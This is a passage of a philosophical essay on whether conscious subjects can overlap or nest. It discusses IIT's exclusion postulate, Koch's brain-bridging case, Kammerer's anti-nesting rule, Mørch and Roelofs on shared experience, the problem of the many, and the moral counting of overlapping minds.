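Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author, describes a thought experiment called brain-bridging, in which IIT implies a similar jump. Engineers gradually add artificial links between the neurons of one person's brain and those of another's. At first there are two minds that influence each other. Once the joint system becomes more integrated than either brain, both minds disappear and a single mind spanning the two brains replaces them.

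Let A be the main complex in one brain and B the main complex in the other, with invented φs values of 10 and 9 ibits. For simplicity, suppose that the new links do not change these values and that the only candidates are A, B and the joint system AB. While there are few links, the weakest cut through AB is the one that separates A from B. Each new link increases the loss that cut would cause, so φs(AB) rises.

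| Links between the brains | φs(A) | φs(B) | φs(AB) | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 0 | A and B |
| Few | 10 | 9 | 4 | A and B |
| Many | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | A and B |
| Just below the threshold | 10 | 9 | 9.99 | A and B |
| One link more | 10 | 9 | 10.01 | AB |

When the combined system AB reaches 9.5, it scores higher than B, but B keeps its experience because A scores higher still and excludes AB. AB must therefore score higher than both A and B to replace them. The 0.2% rise that takes AB past this threshold ends two subjects and creates a third, and removing the last link brings the original two back.

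The last link might have no effect on anyone's behaviour. In IIT, a system's φs depends on what its units would do in every possible state, so a link can raise φs before it has carried a signal. Both people could lose their separate experiences while speaking and still finish their sentences.

By this stage the two brains would be exchanging a great deal of information, so it is plausible that they would eventually have one mind, but it is harder to accept that this would happen suddenly. The online essay *Mind is uncountable* criticises IIT for allowing an infinitesimal physical change to produce a drastic mental one. Sharp thresholds do occur in nature, for example when water freezes, but freezing changes how the molecules move. In the example, A and B have the same internal connections and the same scores on either side of the threshold.

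Real brains would offer many more candidates, such as A together with a small region of B. The border might then move in several steps, with one subject gaining neurons as the other lost them. Some of the jumps might be smaller, but each would still be sudden, and two subjects cannot become one unless at least one of them ceases to exist. Schwitzgebel and Nelson could avoid a sharp threshold by denying that there is always a definite number of subjects, but IIT's proponents would have to give up exclusion to say this.

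Mørch's proposal that simple experiences fuse under a law of nature would at least explain why something happens at the threshold. The view of matter behind this proposal is Russellian panpsychism. But in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Mørch argues that the two theories are incompatible as they stand, mainly because of a problem about grain. Mørch suggests that modifying the exclusion postulate or changing the rule for choosing a conscious system's grain might fix this.

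### If behaviour is not the test

IIT's proponents can accept that the members' behaviour would stay the same, because the theory is designed to separate consciousness from behaviour. They could compare a voter who complains of a toothache without feeling it to the unconscious feed-forward "zombies" described in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*.

But the voter's brain is organised the same way before and after the decisive ballot, so its inner workings cannot explain why the toothache stops hurting. The only explanation is the exclusion postulate, which is the claim in dispute.

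The reply also weakens the evidence for IIT. Researchers look for the main complex by comparing brain activity with what people report about their experiences. If people could lose all experience and still give the same reports, the reports would be reliable only as long as no larger system had become conscious in their place, and researchers could not tell from the reports whether one had.

### How integrated real groups are

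A more practical reply is that actual groups are much less integrated than brains, so voting in an election would not make anyone lose consciousness. Schwitzgebel gives figures that seem to count against this reply. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with roughly 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If other people's actions account for even 1/300 of what one eye of each person takes in, visual links between people also number about 10¹⁴. And if 1/300 of the population is watching online video at one megabit per second, that alone transfers 10¹² bits per second.

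These figures measure traffic, whereas φs measures what a system loses at its weakest cut. Schwitzgebel agrees that the amount of traffic isn't enough, since a simple download would not be conscious even at 10¹⁷ bits per second. Under IIT, most of the video adds little to φs because it flows in one direction. A nation also has obvious weak cuts, since separating a small town from the rest of the country would have little effect on what either did next.

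Unpredictable members lower a group's score further. Take a group of 100 people who each choose yes or no every day in response to one another's last choices, and suppose that each makes the expected choice 90% of the time. These figures are invented too. The probability that all 100 make the expected choice is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Even if a cut reduced every choice to a coin toss, the loss would be tiny:

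0.9¹⁰⁰ × log₂[ (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ] ≈ 0.002 ibits

The same arithmetic applies to brains, which weakens the reply. A system of a million on–off units that each enter their expected state 99.99% of the time would, on the same assumption about the cut, lose less than 10⁻³⁷ ibits. To give a brain a substantial score, IIT's proponents would have to identify a grain at which it has fewer units or far more reliable ones. I think brains are very likely more integrated than nations in some sense, but nobody has calculated φs for either, so it remains an assumption that they are more integrated in IIT's sense.

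Even if the assumption is correct, it covers only today's groups. *The Weirdness of the World* mentions that the wrong sort of social networking application could have the same effect as the election, and brain-bridging would create such a system deliberately. Placing today's groups below the threshold doesn't make it more plausible that people would lose consciousness when their group crossed it.

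Some group minds could exist without preventing their members from being conscious. Another reader's comment on *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* suggests that a corporation or the internet might be conscious without having any conscious being as a part, if its parts were things like documents and transactions. Under IIT, too, a group could form its own complex without excluding its members, if that complex included no unit from anyone's main complex.

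### Kammerer's narrower rule

Other philosophers have tried to deny that the United States is conscious without ruling out conscious parts altogether. In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that a nation might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from within its members and only slightly from the relations between them. An extreme case would be an anthead that contained two intelligent pilots in constant conversation instead of ten million insects. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit may recognise a snake largely through its visual subsystems, which then pass the result on to the rest of the animal, and nobody concludes from this that the rabbit is unconscious.

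François Kammerer developed a more precise rule. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, starts from any theory on which a certain functional organisation is normally enough for a conscious state. The rule then adds an exception. A whole lacks that state if some part of it has a role that meets two conditions:

- The part can perform the role only if it has conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
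- Without any part in such a role, the whole would no longer have the organisation that the conscious state requires.

Under this rule, a system is not conscious if the only reason it acts as though it were is that it contains conscious beings who think about it. The rule excludes the United States, which could not wage wars or pass laws unless some of its citizens thought about the country. It does not exclude the antheads, whose insects have no idea of the whole animal. Block's traveller also stays conscious, because an ordinary neuron or particle could do what the tiny creatures do.

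The rule applies to particular conscious states, so it can rule out one of a person's conscious states without affecting the others. Kammerer imagines that the creatures in someone's brain are brilliant mathematicians who make the person talk about a theorem that no human could understand. If they have to keep intervening, the person has no conscious thoughts about the theorem, but still hears the words and has all the usual experiences. If the creatures instead rewire the brain once, so that the person can discuss the theorem without them, the person's thoughts about it are conscious.

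Unlike exclusion, Kammerer's rule takes experience away only from wholes, never from their parts, so no voter could lose consciousness because of an election. The rule does not prevent Block's network of people in China from being conscious, because someone who passes on radio signals according to instructions need not think about the network at all. A functionalist would therefore still have to count the network as conscious. Kammerer accepts that some groups could be conscious, including groups whose members do not know about it.

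Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, regards this as the best defence of an anti-nesting principle so far, but argues that it leads to another kind of arbitrary change. In his example, Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from a stretch of the ocean floor. He handles the feeds in the same way for four days. On Monday he knows nothing about the group as a whole, and on Tuesday he learns about it. On Wednesday he is depressed and wants to stop, but continues because he feels obliged to the group. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this motive. His thoughts about the group are arguably required for his work on Wednesday, so the group would stop seeing the ocean floor that day and start again on Thursday.

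Kammerer had answered a simpler version of the case in the comments on *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*. If a member can do the same job without thinking about the group, then the group does not depend on such thoughts, and the exception doesn't apply. This reply seems to cover Leo too, since on Monday he did the work without them. Schwitzgebel objects that this strict reading of "required" makes the exception almost impossible to satisfy. Perhaps unconscious beings could perform the same functions as American citizens. Conscious thoughts about the country would then not be strictly required either, and the rule would no longer exclude the United States.

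It is also unclear why a part's thoughts about the whole should affect whether the whole has experiences. Kammerer appeals to a version of Occam's razor, on which we should not ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. For example, a puppeteer's intentions explain a puppet's movements, so we do not think the puppet is conscious. Kammerer concedes that some arbitrariness remains, but adds that every theory of consciousness faces the question of why one physical state comes with experience and another does not.

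Schwitzgebel replies that if explanations in terms of parts always took priority, cells or molecules might explain human behaviour well enough to make human consciousness unnecessary too. Explanations in terms of individuals are also not always simpler. An army may land at a certain beach because the beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through the separate motives of every general, sergeant and private would be far more complicated.

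## Arguments for and against shared experience

Putnam's exception, Kammerer's rule and the exclusion postulate all specify which physical systems lack experience. Some philosophers start instead from experience and ask whether two subjects could share a single experience, such as one taste of coffee. If they could not, and if overlapping conscious systems would have to share experiences, every theory of consciousness would need to rule out such overlap, including those that don't use integrated information.

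The main argument against shared experience comes from a debate about panpsychism. Panpsychists must explain how tiny subjects could add up to a human one, which philosophers call the combination problem. Cosmopsychists hope to avoid it by regarding the whole universe as the one fundamental subject, and people as parts of it. Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, replies that cosmopsychists face the same problem in reverse, because both views need one subject to be part of another.

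### Unified and bounded experiences

Miller's argument adds the idea of boundedness to that of phenomenal unity. A set of experiences is bounded if its members are unified with each other and with no experience outside the set. Miller holds that any subject's experiences must be both unified and bounded, and finds this idea in the psychologist William James. In 1890 James wrote that nothing in nature is more sharply divided than the thoughts of different people. He thought the only breaks possible within one mind were gaps in time and abrupt changes in quality.

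Mørch extends the argument to all theories of consciousness. Let A be the taste of Proust's madeleine, B the warmth of the tea and C the memory of Combray. Suppose that there is a subject who has all three, and a smaller subject inside it who has only A and B:

1. For ABC to be a subject, A and B must be unified with C.
2. For AB to be a subject, A and B must be unified with nothing else, and so not with C.
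3. A and B cannot be both unified with C and not unified with C.

If ABC is a subject, then, AB is not. It is only part of one.

Mørch takes the argument to exclude every kind of overlap, but it is less clear that it excludes partial overlap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition allows B to be unified with both A and C while A is not unified with C. In that case, neither AB nor BC is bounded, because B is unified with something outside each pair. ABC is not unified, and B alone is not bounded. No set that includes B qualifies as a subject, so B has no subject, although Mørch thinks that every experience needs one. The way to avoid this result is to rule out the pattern by holding that unity is transitive, so that A and C must be unified if both are unified with B. That is a substantial claim, and it does not follow from the definition of a subject.

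### If subjects are more than their experiences

The contradiction depends on the deflationary view that a subject is just a bundle of experiences. On the substantive view, two subjects could both have A and B while only one of them had C, just as two people can own a house jointly while only one of them also owns the garage. This view also explains why nobody would notice the overlap. A person who tastes the cake has access to the taste, but not to the fact that another subject has it too.

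Mørch therefore argues against the substantive view itself. Hume observed that when we introspect, we find experiences but never a separate thing that has them. Kant's followers answer that we need such a thing to explain why some experiences belong together, but a relation of unity between the experiences would explain that as well. Mørch concludes that substantive subjects are unnecessary, and that positing two for a single experience would be even more excessive.

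Parsimony can make overlap unlikely but not impossible. Arguments from parsimony also work best against nonphysical subjects of the kind Descartes proposed. A materialist could hold that the subject is the brain, or a region of it. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, mentions this option, on which the parts of a subject are parts of an organism or organ. Such a subject is distinct from its experiences, but it isn't an extra entity, because everyone already accepts that brains and their regions exist. It is also unsurprising that introspection fails to find such a subject, since introspection doesn't reveal neurons either. Mørch's choice between a bundle and an additional substance leaves out this view, on which overlapping subjects would add little to what is already accepted to exist.

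### A second kind of unity

A defender of overlap who accepts the bundle view could posit two unity relations, one that holds among A, B and C and another that holds only between A and B. The second relation would give the smaller subject its own kind of boundary, which would remove the contradiction.

People call several relations between experiences unity. Visual experiences resemble each other more than they resemble sounds, and the colour and shape of a cup appear to belong to one object. But neither relation marks the border of a subject, since a single experience can include sights, sounds and many objects. Mørch objects that we know of only one relation that does, and that we imagine other people's experiences as unified in the same way. If a second such relation were of the same kind, it would be the unity that A and B already have as part of ABC. If it were of a different kind, we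 would have no idea what it was like.

This makes the second relation look invented, but our not having noticed it is weak evidence against it. If a smaller subject's unity differed from the whole's, the whole might be unable to detect the difference.

Miller prefers to keep one kind of unity and make it relative to a subject. Experiences A and B are unified with C for the larger subject but not for the smaller one, which does not have C. Similarly, a river can form the border of a province while running through the middle of a country. Miller adds that this does not require duplicate relations between A and B, because the smaller subject experiences fewer of the relations that exist.

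The phrase "for the smaller subject" presupposes that there is a smaller subject. On the bundle view, we pick out a subject by finding which experiences are unified, so we cannot first pick out the subject and then ask what is unified for it. Mørch makes this objection, and Miller suspects in a footnote that the solution is unavailable to anyone who thinks subjects are identical to experiences. It is still available to someone who thinks subjects are brains or brain regions, since we can tell these apart without first knowing which experiences are unified.

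### Unity without a boundary

The contradiction also disappears if a subject does not need a boundary. The unity between A and B could be enough to make AB a subject, whether or not they are also unified with C. The philosopher Luke Roelofs defended this view in a 2019 book. The view implies that any selection from a person's experience, such as half of the visual field, or hunger together with one sound, has a subject.

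Roelofs makes this easier to accept by distinguishing a subject in a minimal sense from a person. A combination of hunger and one sound has a point of view only in the sense that there is something it is like to have both. It has no beliefs, plans or character, because these require much more structure.

Miller considers a similar option, "unbound" subjects, and thinks it suits panpsychism better than cosmopsychism. A panpsychist can say that particles lack a boundary while people have one. But if people are parts of a conscious universe, then people lack a boundary, which conflicts with how separate each person's experiences seem from everyone else's.

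Mørch replies to Roelofs that we cannot conceive of a set of experiences that is unified and bounded but has no subject, whereas we can easily conceive that our visual experiences, which are unified with each other and with our thoughts, have no subject of their own. Mørch infers that the definition of a subject should include the boundary.

The comparison shows at most that unity without a boundary doesn't guarantee a subject, not that it rules one out. Mørch even grants that one might imagine one's visual experiences having their own subject without any clear contradiction. If so, only the definition that requires a boundary makes nested subjects impossible, and the bundle view itself does not. Mørch can still ask why only some unified sets should be subjects, since on the bundle view there are only experiences and their relations. Roelofs avoids the question by counting every unified set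 as a subject. But then it is unclear whether calling AB a subject adds anything to the fact that A and B are unified. It would if there were a point of view that included A and B but not C, and Roelofs tries in other work to describe what that would be like.

### How subjects might combine

Roelofs's doctoral thesis, *Combining Minds* (2015), defends two claims. The weaker is that a subject can have other subjects as parts. The stronger, which Roelofs calls combinationism, is that the experiences of the parts, together with relations such as causation, can fully explain the experiences of the whole, as facts about bricks and their arrangement explain the shape of a wall. Mørch's fusion of simple experiences does not count as combination, because the earlier experiences produce a new one instead of composing it. Both of Roelofs's claims concern what is possible, so showing that human beings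 have conscious parts would take a further argument.

Combinationism is stronger than the common idea that a complex experience consists of simpler ones. Most people would accept that seeing a red square involves seeing red, without supposing that something in them sees only the red. If there are such smaller subjects, their experiences must somehow be unified across the border between one subject and another. Roelofs sets out an argument that this is impossible:

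1. Suppose that one subject has experience *e*₁, another has *e*₂, and the two experiences are unified.
2. Unified experiences are parts of a larger experience, which includes both.
3. Every experience has a subject, so some subject has the larger experience and therefore has both *e*₁ and *e*₂.
4. No experience can have more than one subject.
5. The subject of the larger experience must then be identical to each of the first two, so they were one subject all along.

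Roelofs accepts the second and third steps but rejects the fourth, and instead proposes a weaker principle that subjects with no parts in common cannot share an experience, but a whole can share one with its parts.

Wholes and parts share many other features, so a pain could belong to both a person and part of the person's brain without there being two pains. When someone scratches the roof of a car, the car and its roof both have a scratch, but there is only one scratch. If a person whose head, torso and four limbs weigh 10 kg each stands on a scale, it shows 60 kg, not 120 kg, even though the whole and its parts are both on it.

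The weaker principle preserves much of the idea that experience is private. Anyone can in principle examine a stone, but only a subject who has a pain can know it directly. Roelofs thinks this contrast still holds if the pain belongs to both a whole and one of its parts, since no outsider gains access to it.

Two separate people could also have unified experiences, provided that together they formed a third subject. Roelofs imagines radio transmitters that unify some of one person's experiences with some of another's. The two people would remain distinct, and the pair would have the experiences of both. On this view, both people in Koch's brain-bridging case could survive inside the larger subject instead of being replaced by it.

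#### What sharing might feel like

It is hard to imagine having an experience that is unified with one you don't have. Roelofs compares having such an experience to seeing a coffee cup. The viewer sees only the front, but the cup looks like a solid object with a back, so the back is indirectly present to the viewer. Phenomenologists call this co-presentation. If two people's experiences were unified, each person might be aware of their own experience as one side of something with another side.

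A pupil can know a teacher so well that they cannot read a page without being aware of what the teacher would think of it. This resembles shared experience, but the awareness comes from the pupil's own mental model of the teacher and can continue after the teacher dies. If their experiences were really unified, the awareness would come from what the teacher was experiencing at the time.

The unity within one person's experience should be the same relation. This creates a difficulty, because neither experience is hidden from a person who has both. Roelofs replies that someone who looks at a cup in front of a mirror sees its back in the mirror while still seeing the front as the front of a whole cup. What is hidden in one experience can be given in another. Similarly, the taste and the warmth could each point to the other even though the person has both.

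This gives the smaller subject AB a definite point of view. It would taste the cake and feel the warmth, with some sense that there was more to the experience than it could access. The proposal also implies that if citizens' experiences were unified in a national mind, each citizen should have some such sense of the others' experiences, but hardly anyone reports this. However, co-presentation can carry very little information, as when someone glimpses a movement through a window at night, so people might not notice a faint version.

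#### Experiences that pass to every whole

Roelofs's book adds a principle of experience inheritance, which *Putting our minds together* questions. Under this principle, whenever a member of a group has an experience, the group as a whole has the same experience. If a woman in Lima has a headache and a man in Oslo enjoys a meal, the pair has both the headache and the enjoyment, even if they have never met.

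The comparison with the scratch supports this only if experience is a property that a whole has whenever one of its parts does. A car has a scratch if its roof does, but it isn't small because one of its bolts is small. The pair also seems to lack a point of view, since there is nothing it is like to have the headache and the enjoyment together. Miller rejects such "scattered" subjects because we cannot imagine being one. Roelofs acknowledges the problem of things like galaxies that contain conscious beings but do not appear to be conscious themselves. A defender of shared experience could apply the principle only where the experiences of the parts are unified.

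### Coffee in Naples and Edinburgh

The philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile argued in 2010 that an experience cannot belong to two subjects because its character depends on the rest of what the subject experiences. Mørch reports his example of coffee that tastes slightly different in Naples and Edinburgh because the taste is part of a different total experience in each city. Basile's argument has two premises. The first, phenomenal holism, is that experiences that occur together determine one another's character. The second is that an experience is essentially the way it feels, so a different feeling is a different experience.

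Suppose that a large subject has A and C, and a smaller subject inside it has only A. By the first premise, C affects how A feels to the large subject. The small subject does not have C, so A must feel different to it. By the second premise, there are then two experiences, not one. On this argument, subjects could share an experience only if their total experiences were the same.

Holism may not be as strong as the first premise requires. The best examples come from perception. Three black discs with wedges cut out can look like whole discs behind a white triangle, but only when they are arranged in the right way. Such examples do not show that the sound of traffic changes the taste of every cup of coffee. According to Mørch, the philosopher Barry Dainton raised several doubts about the strong holism that Basile needs and defended a different kind, which may not be enough for the argument.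 As Roelofs describes Dainton's version, being unified with other experiences is itself a feature of an experience's character. The coffee could then taste the same in both cities and still differ in what accompanied it.

Roelofs objects that Basile's argument fails even if strong holism is true, because it confuses two kinds of context. The examples suggest that an experience depends on what it is *unified with*, but the argument requires it to depend on what else *its subject experiences*. A is unified with C even when we consider A as an experience of the smaller subject. C therefore influences how A feels to both subjects, and A feels the same to both, although only one of them has C. Goff and Roelofs's *In defence of phenomenal sharing* also defends the possibility of sharing, and Mørch attributes this reply to them as well.

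If the reply is correct, a subject could have the taste of coffee in Naples without any experience of Naples. That is not especially strange, since a bad mood can spoil a meal for someone who hasn't noticed the mood. The discs are a harder case, because a subject who saw just one of them would have to see it as partly covered without seeing the triangle that covers it. Roelofs needs co-presentation here to explain how an experience can reflect something that its subject does not experience.

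The philosopher Sam Coleman makes a related argument about one subject who experiences only red and another who experiences only blue. If they combined, the resulting subject would seem to have to experience only red and only blue at once. Roelofs distinguishes between not experiencing blue and experiencing red *as excluding* blue. The first subject may lack any experience of blue, but the whole need not lack it too, just as a house with no asbestos in one room may have asbestos in another. Once the red and the blue are unified, neither need feel as if it excluded the other.

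### One process, two experiences

Conscious systems can share parts without sharing experiences, which offers a way around Mørch's contradiction. Suppose that neurons X, Y and Z form a conscious system that experiences the taste, the warmth and the memory, while X and Y form a smaller one that experiences a taste and some warmth. The contradiction arises if both systems share a single taste. If each has its own, the two tastes belong to separate bounded sets, and no experience is both unified and not unified with another.

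Philosophers face the same choice about person-like things that overlap with people, such as all of a person except one finger. *The problem of too many mental tokens reconsidered* asks whether we share each of our mental states with these things or have separate, matching states. (A "token" is a particular occurrence, as opposed to a type.) It argues that the second answer implies too many mental states, at least in cases where one person later splits into two.

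To rule out overlapping systems, Mørch would need to show that the activity of X and Y cannot contribute to two experiences of taste. That claim is plausible on theories that tie an experience to a local process. If an experience of squares is a loop of activity in the visual areas, then a brain region and a whole brain that both contain the loop contain the same experience. Anyone who also accepts the bundle view and its boundary must conclude that either the region or the brain is a subject, or neither is, but not both.

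The premise is much less plausible on theories that, like IIT, tie an experience to a whole system. The pair aB and the trio aBC have different cause–effect structures, so their experiences would be distinct even if they felt similar. Mørch offers the argument to IIT's proponents as a replacement for their own defence of exclusion, but the inference from experiences to systems is especially weak under IIT's account of experience.

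Elsewhere, Mørch also allows that conjoined twins with connected brains may have matching but separate experiences. Someone who wants to exclude such duplicates in a single brain therefore needs a different objection, most obviously that there would be too many of them. If a brain contained a vast number of overlapping conscious systems, each would have its own experience of a taste. This duplication would matter a great deal if the experience were a pain.

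### Haircuts, neurons and painkillers

Some philosophers reject overlap because of its moral consequences. According to Mørch, Merricks argued in 2003 that if persons overlapped, every haircut would be murder, since it would destroy persons made partly of the hair. Mørch notes that this argument concerns persons more than consciousness, because experience does not depend on hair.

Jonathan Simon gave a version in 2018 that avoids this difficulty. If conscious systems overlap, someone with more neurons contains more of them and should have a higher moral status, which Simon considers absurd. Suppose that the conscious part of one person's brain has a million neurons and another person's has two million, and that any system made up of all but two of these neurons is also conscious. The first person would contain about 500 billion such systems and the second about 2 trillion, four times as many.

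Mørch doubts that such arguments will persuade anyone who takes overlap seriously, because the moral intuitions behind them are no firmer than the intuition against overlap. Exclusion also has odd moral consequences, since a painkiller might benefit only one of two physically identical systems.

Roelofs and Jeff Sebo suggested another reply in a 2024 paper, which Mørch summarises. Perhaps the number of pains matters morally, and not the number of subjects who have each one. If overlapping subjects share a single pain, it counts once, and the person with more neurons gains no additional moral weight. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, an earlier talk on their joint project, Sebo asked how to count one unit of pleasure shared by two minds. Sebo was inclined to count it once, along with any further pleasure it caused in either mind. For example, if each mind was separately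 delighted to be having such a good time, there would be more pleasure in total.

This way of counting also answers the argument about haircuts. When the hair is cut, the person who includes it ceases to exist, but if only experiences matter, nothing of value is lost, because all of that person's experiences continue in the person who remains.

Javier-Castellanos (2021) argues against a reply of this kind in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* In the paper's example, Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, there is only one painkiller, and Manuel will later split into two people. On one theory of personal identity, those two people already exist and share Manuel's body, so giving Manuel the painkiller would seem to help two people instead of one. Most of us think that the split gives no reason to favour Manuel. Defenders of the theory can reply that the two people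 share one pain, but Javier-Castellanos argues that this does not solve the problem.

Whatever one concludes about Manuel, a pain shouldn't be counted once unless the subjects share it. One way to avoid Mørch's contradiction is to say that every overlapping system has its own experiences, but then every system also has its own pain. Simon's conclusion follows again, because the person with more neurons has more pains, not just more subjects of the same pain. Defenders of overlap can avoid this by accepting shared experiences, but they must then give up either the bundle view of subjects or the requirement that a subject has a boundary.

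Counting would still be difficult where the systems share only some of their experiences. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* considers whether China as a whole has a mind. One could count the citizens and add the nation, perhaps with a different weight. But China without one inessential citizent might also qualify as a mind, and it is unclear whether this near-duplicate deserves its own weight. Its pains add nothing to the total if they are the nation's pains, but if they are separate, the total depends on how many citizens are inessential in this way.

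## Other rules for choosing among overlapping candidates

China without one inessential citizen is a case of the problem of the many, which the philosopher Peter Unger set out in 1980 with the example of a cloud. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually, even if it looks from the ground like one thing with an edge, and nothing determines whether a droplet near the edge is part of the cloud. Each choice of which doubtful droplets to include gives a slightly different set, and all these sets seem about equally good candidates for being the cloud. If 1,000 droplets are doubtful, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10³⁰¹. Unless something picks out one of them, the sky seems to contain either a vast number of clouds or none.

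The same puzzle arises for brains on almost any theory of consciousness. Mørch argued that a global workspace would still function as a global workspace without one of its neurons. The neuron can stay in place and fire as before, but count as part of the surroundings, like the cells of the eye. A workspace of a million neurons therefore contains a million slightly smaller workspaces, each leaving out a different neuron, and if broadcasting is enough for consciousness, all of them are conscious.

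IIT deals with such near-copies by giving each an exact score and keeping the one that scores highest. A theory without such a score needs another rule, which must also handle candidates at different levels, such as a visual area, the brain around it and the nation around the brain. A rule that removes near-copies may still leave candidates at several levels.

### From clouds to dualism

Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, uses the puzzle to attack physicalism, the view that facts about experience are nothing over and above physical facts. One version of the argument concerns a person sitting in a chair:

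1. There is exactly one conscious being in the chair.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one of the overlapping human-shaped collections of matter in the chair is conscious.
3. If physicalism is true and one of these collections is conscious, many of them are.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The collections differ only in things like loose hairs, dying skin cells and atoms entering or leaving the body. Anyone who thinks the subject is a brain can make the same argument with neurons.

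Cutter supports the third step with a principle of proportion: a tiny physical difference cannot *amount to* a huge difference in experience, although it can cause one. One more straw can break a camel's back, but the difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine cannot consist in a microscopic detail. So if one collection is in agony, a collection with one atom fewer must feel something.

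The same puzzle applies to clouds and tables, but nobody becomes a dualist about them. Cutter's explanation is that nothing is better or worse off for being a table, so we can harmlessly say that only the largest table-like thing is a table. Pain is different because it is bad for whatever has it. A physicalist who follows Sider would say that a brain without one neuron is not in pain, but only part of something that is. Cutter objects, much as Merricks did, that the smaller brain would still be in a state just like agony, and calls this answer a "wretched subterfuge", a phrase borrowed from Kant.

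Jonathan Simon, whose moral argument about larger brains has a similar basis, also used the problem of the many to argue against physicalism. Cutter adds that extra subjects would matter morally even if every body contained the same number. Perhaps a person doesn't have to accept torture to spare two others, but does have to accept it to spare a million. If every body contained half a million subjects, sparing two people would spare a million subjects. A defender of many subjects could answer that the threshold should depend on the ratio, since the person making the sacrifice would also contain half a million subjects.

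A physicalist might instead say that exactly one collection is conscious but that it is vague which one. On one theory of vagueness, there is a fact about which one, but nobody can know it, because the meanings of vague words depend on minute details of how people use them. Cutter replies that a slight change in usage would then have made "conscious" stand for a property that the speakers lacked. On another theory, there is no fact about which collection is conscious, which raises the question of whether experience can be indeterminate.

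Dualists have more options here. A substance dualist, who believes in immaterial subjects, can hold that laws of nature pair the whole group of overlapping collections with one such subject. Unger later used the problem to argue for a view of this kind. A dualist who thinks the subject is a physical thing with an additional, non-physical property can hold that the laws give this property to only one collection, perhaps at random. The tiny difference between two collections would then cause the difference in experience without constituting it. Simon considers laws of attraction and repulsion that keep subjects unified and stop them from forming too close together.

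However, dualism allows there to be a single subject without requiring it. Cutter accepts that laws that produce too many subjects are just as easy to describe, and prefers laws that produce one because there seems to be only one subject in the chair. That claim is the first step of the argument, and Cutter regards it as common sense and firmer than any philosophical argument against it. Roelofs, who accepts overlapping subjects, would reject it, and introspection cannot decide the matter.

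Physicalists can also deny that the extra collections exist. Some philosophers hold that the only material things are elementary particles and living organisms, which would mean that no object consists of a brain minus one neuron. IIT's claim that excluded systems do not truly exist is similar. But it can also be unclear whether an atom is part of an organism, so these philosophers still need a way to determine which atoms belong to one.

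### The largest workspace or loop

A physicalist who wants one subject per brain can also apply a maximality requirement, as IIT does, but to a property other than integrated information. Under one version, a set of neurons is conscious if it works as a global workspace and is not part of a larger set that does.

Choosing the largest workspace is a poor rule unless the theory also specifies what each neuron must contribute. If we add an idle neuron to a workspace, the enlarged set still broadcasts the same information, so the largest workspace could include the whole brain and much else. A theorist can require every member to take part in the broadcasting, but some neurons will take part only a little. The workspace then has an unclear boundary, like the cloud's, and the rule does not determine which borderline neurons to include.

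It is also unclear why size should matter. Global workspace theorists connect consciousness with broadcasting because broadcasting makes information available to many processes, but that doesn't explain why a set that broadcasts widely should lose its experience when it belongs to a slightly larger one. IIT's proponents at least try to derive their measure from the nature of experience, even if the derivation has gaps. The main reason for choosing the largest workspace seems to be that it gives the number of subjects people expect.

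Lamme's recurrent loops allow a neater rule, which is to choose every loop that isn't part of a larger one. A set of neurons is a loop if signals can travel from any member to any other without leaving the set. If two loops share a neuron, signals can pass through it from any member of one to any member of the other, so the two together form a larger loop. The chosen loops therefore never overlap. In the chain where A and C each have two-way connections with B, AB and BC are both loops, but the rule chooses only ABC. It uses no scores, so overlapping sets can't tie.

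The largest loops are too large, because two-way routes connect most of the brain and extend beyond the skull. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, point to the feedback between a person and a keyboard or a car. Two people in conversation also form a loop. To count them as separate subjects, a theorist must ignore connections below a certain strength, and any particular strength looks arbitrary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make the same objection to theories that pick out a region of high connectivity surrounded by a "moat" of low connectivity. It is unclear how low the connectivity in the moat must be, or why shallower moats inside the region don't divide it into several subjects.

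Under these rules too, whether a system has its own experience depends on its surroundings. A loop confined to the visual areas would have its own experience until signals began to flow between it and a larger loop. It would then lose that experience, even if its own activity stayed the same.

### Fusion

The fusion view gives a different account of the losing candidates, on which the experiences of parts disappear into a new experience of the whole. The philosopher William Seager developed a version before Mørch. According to *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, his physical examples are black holes and quantum entanglement, in which the ingredients lose their individuality and are replaced by a new, indivisible unit. Nothing like this seems to happen in a working brain. Mørch replies that a fused whole can still have parts, as long as it is more fundamental than they are, and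 that it need not look like a single unit to a physicist.

Fusion explains why overlapping subjects would compete, which IIT's proponents struggle to explain. If the simple experience of a neuron goes into one fusion, it is no longer available for another, just as an egg cannot go into two cakes. A person would therefore have no conscious neurons and no conscious brain region formed from the same experiences.

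But this does not determine which neurons fuse. If the law of fusion applies whenever enough neurons interact closely enough, then it applies both to the brain and to the brain without one neuron. Mørch's proposed trigger is maximal integrated information, so the fusion view uses IIT's selection rule. The main drawback is that the view's undetectable laws of nature would also have to determine which of the near-copies fuses.

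#### The conflict over grain

Mørch found that combining IIT with Russellian panpsychism, the metaphysical view behind fusion, is harder than it looks. If integrated information in the human brain peaks at the grain of neurons, then according to IIT, nothing below that grain affects the experience. Replacing the neurons with silicon devices that behaved identically at that grain would therefore leave the person's experience unchanged.

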